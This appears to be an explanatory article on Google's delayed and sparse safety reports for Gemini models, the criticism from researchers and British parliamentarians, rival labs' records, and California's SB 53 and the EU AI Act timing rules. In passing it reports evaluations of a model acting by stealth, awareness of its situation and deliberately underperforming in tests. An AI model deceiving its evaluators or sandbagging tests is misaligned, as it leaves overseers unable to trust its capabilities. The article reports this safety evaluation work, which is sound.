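Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with an "experimental" label and no model card, as it had 2.0 Flash. This time the missing model card drew attention. Google had announced that the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", and by 2 April Fortune's reporters were asking where the safety report was.

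The criticism that followed was mostly about 2.5 Pro and only partly applies to the 2.0 models. The card for 2.0 Flash took 125 days to appear, compared with 22 for 2.5 Pro, but the White House pledge applies more clearly to 2.5 Pro, which was stronger relative to its competitors.

### Google's explanation

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, then Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch why there was no report. According to TIME, Doshi said that 2.5 Pro was an experimental release and that Google had already run safety tests on it. Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them. Google would publish a card describing the tests at the production launch.

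The word "limited" is the weak point in this explanation, because five days earlier Google had opened the model to everyone who used the free Gemini app, which TIME put at hundreds of millions of people. Google wrote on X that it wanted "to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap", which sounds like a product launch. Some restrictions remained on what people could do with the model, but the public could still use it.

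Doshi's rule also doesn't match what Google did with either model. Google launched 2.0 Flash for production use on 5 February and published its card ten weeks later. It published the card for 2.5 Pro in April, while that model was still a preview and about two months from being finished. Press attention may have led Google to publish that card sooner, though Google never said so.

It is reasonable to wait because an experimental model can change within weeks, and a card written for one version may not fit the next. Google did replace the March version of 2.5 Pro on 6 May, but it handled the change easily by adding a second column of results to the existing card. And if Google finished its tests before the release, as Doshi said, it already had results to publish.

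### What Google published about 2.5 Pro

The first card appeared on 16 April. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes it as six pages long, while TIME describes it as eight. Both found little in it about safety testing. On 28 April, 34 days after the model's release, Google added what TIME described as a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. The document reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

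Google updated the card again on 9 May, and that version is a good deal more informative than the one for 2.0 Flash. It has a section on the Frontier Safety Framework, with results for each area of risk:

- **Cyberattacks.** The March version of 2.5 Pro solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and four of 12 hard ones. On what appears to be the same set, 2.0 Flash had solved four medium challenges and at most one hard one.
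- **Machine learning research.** The model's average score was 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which 1 corresponds to an expert's reference solution.
- **Deceptive alignment.** The model solved two of five challenges on acting by stealth and two of 11 on awareness of its own situation.

Although 2.5 Pro stayed below every critical capability level, it reached the early-warning threshold for one of the cybersecurity levels. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. It also repeated some of the cybersecurity tests on the May version, which stayed below the critical level.

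The framework worked roughly as Google designed it. But an early warning about hacking ability is the kind of result people wanted to see when the model came out, and by 9 May free users had had access to it for about six weeks.

### Had Google finished testing?

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, was the most prominent early critic. He called the first card "meager" and said it showed "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". The card lacked important results, such as those from red teaming, which suggested to him that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, and perhaps still hadn't.

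Google had already responded on 2 April, when a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had carried out development and assurance evaluations before the release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

That statement doesn't mention the dangerous capability tests under the Frontier Safety Framework. In the May card, Google wrote that its tests on the 2.0 models had left it confident that 2.5 would probably stay below the critical capability levels. Google could therefore have released 2.5 Pro based partly on tests of the previous model, and finished testing the new one afterwards. The framework's safety margin between rounds of testing allows for this. If so, Google told the truth about its ordinary safety tests, and Bankston was right to suspect that some of the others weren't complete. The published documents don't give the dates of the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether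 this happened.

Bankston also considered a more innocent explanation, that Google had finished testing but now withheld results until a model was available to all its users. This fits the facts poorly, because free users already had the model when the card came out.

Bankston also feared that Google would stop reporting on versions fine-tuned for special purposes, such as coding or cybersecurity, because it planned only one full report per model family. These versions can behave very differently from the model they come from. Google published the promised report, *Gemini 2.5*, in June. It has since published separate cards for some specialised versions, so this fear has not come true so far.

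### The parliamentarians' letter

The dispute resumed on 29 August 2025, when the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" the commitments it made at Seoul and wrote that the release of 2.5 Pro "sets a dangerous precedent".

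The lawmakers' main argument was about the word "deployment". They wrote that calling a publicly accessible model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that they asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. They also wanted a set timeline for publishing safety evaluations of all future models.

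Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Google maintained that it had done safety testing, though it had not let anyone see the results. Croft's other question, about how much of Google's investment goes on public safety and reassurance, is fairer.

Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". The spokesperson said that Google's models go through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google had also denied breaking its commitments in April, when it called the suggestion "inaccurate".

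Google then told TIME that it had given the institute 2.5 Pro only after the public release. The institute's work therefore couldn't have informed the decision to release the model on 25 March. Google also named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. In April, its document had mentioned only unnamed "third-party external testers", and it had not answered Fortune's direct questions about government testing. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, so this lack of disclosure is probably the critics' strongest point, and it doesn't depend on a publication deadline.

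### Was this the right complaint?

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, who had earlier found that Google's framework contained too few commitments, was not convinced that Google had broken its pledges. They set no publication date, so a late report could still satisfy them. He also thought that companies' internal use of new models carried more risk than public releases, and that Meta and xAI had done worse than Google.

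He is right about the wording, which makes it hard to prove a violation from timing alone. The wording also explains why the parliamentarians asked for a timeline. Without one, a company can keep its promise by publishing a report when hundreds of millions of people are already using the model, too late to help them decide whether to use it.

The point about internal use is also a good one, because a company's own staff may work with its strongest models for months with little outside scrutiny, and a prompt model card doesn't change that. But this is a reason to ask for more disclosure, not a reason for Google to delay what it had promised. Misuse by outsiders, such as using a model to help with hacking, also becomes a much larger concern once the model is public.

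Google's rivals also had safety reports that were late, short or missing. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first 2.5 Pro card. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July, and its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which covers malicious use and loss of control, is dated 20 August, about six weeks later. TIME wrote in late August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model, which was slightly out of date.

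Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The group didn't claim that Google was the only offender. Miller wanted "real regulation" instead of company pledges. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary at the time, had said in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government had since delayed its plans.

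### Google's model cards since mid-2025

Google's timing improved before the letter appeared. It released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version for harder reasoning problems, on 1 August 2025. Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives the same date for the latest update to the model's card, so the card must have been available at release.

| Model | Release | Card date on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
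| 2.5 Computer Use, preview | 7 October 2025 | 7 October 2025 |
| 3 Pro, preview | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026, in the week of Google's I/O conference | 19 May 2026 |
| 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, selected users; 10 November, general release | Not listed on 23 November |
| 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Not listed on 23 November |

Google published model cards for the two previews on the day each was released, although the rule Doshi described in April 2025 would have let it wait until they were finished. One of them, Computer Use, which operates a web browser, is a specialised version of 2.5 Pro, the sort of model Bankston had worried about.

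Google also began to publish more. *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it contains more essential information than earlier cards, and Google published a separate document on the model's dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the company chooses which scenarios to test for using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement. It concedes that the company's estimates of harm are "highly uncertain". A commenter on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, wrote that Google had done better than with Gemini 2.5 because it published the card and safety results at the same time as the public release.

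This split between two documents is now Google's stated practice. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, full results and mitigation plans go into safety reports, and model cards summarise them.

The largest of these reports so far is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October 2026, which runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for the 2.0 Flash card. It has sections on independent testing for weapons-related, cyber and manipulation risks, on how well Google's safeguards withstand jailbreaks, and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. It also covers risks inside the company, including how far AI is automating AI research. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although some parts of the work were becoming automated. The list dates Argon's card 13 October, the day Google published the post *Developing Gemini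 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

The record for other recent models is less clear. The list gives 27 August 2026 for Gemini Omni Flash, but that is the date of the latest update, so it doesn't show whether the first card came with the release.

Google advertised Carbon's cybersecurity abilities when it announced the model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and at first offered it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Google planned to gather feedback and work on the model's guardrails before a wider release, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). This was much closer to the limited trial Doshi had described than the launch of 2.5 Pro was.

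The limited stage lasted 13 days. On 10 November Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Neon followed eight days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Neither model was on Google's list on 23 November. Google may have returned to publishing cards late, but it could equally have been slow to update the list or have published the documents elsewhere, so the models' absence from the list doesn't show that the safety information was missing.

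### What the law requires in California and Europe

Google's 2023 and 2024 promises were voluntary. Two sets of legal rules now cover the timing of safety reports, and neither has a separate category for "experimental" releases.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report on their websites "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including Google, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. The state's attorney general can seek penalties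 of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It makes an exception for giving someone a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A company could argue that an experimental release falls under this exception because it mainly wants feedback. That argument would probably work for a small group of testers, but it would be much harder to make for a release like that of 2.5 Pro, because Google said it wanted the model in more people's hands. Carbon's first two weeks fall in between, since the defenders were giving feedback but presumably also using the model in their work. The exception can hardly cover the general release on 10 November.

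The law also covers internal use, which Stein-Perlman was concerned about. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but the public can't see these summaries.

The European Union's AI Act began to impose duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before August 2025, such as 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply. The duties are triggered by "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Act exempts research, development and prototyping before that point. A free preview open to the European public would very likely count as being on the market, whatever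 its label.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that Google has signed, sets out the timing. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report on any model with systemic risk by the time they place it on the market. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it supplies an interim report first. By comparison, Google's first, thin card for 2.5 Pro came 16 working days after the release.

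The European report, however, goes to the regulator, and signatories need to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could therefore meet its European deadline without publishing anything on launch day, so the Californian rule is more useful to people outside government.
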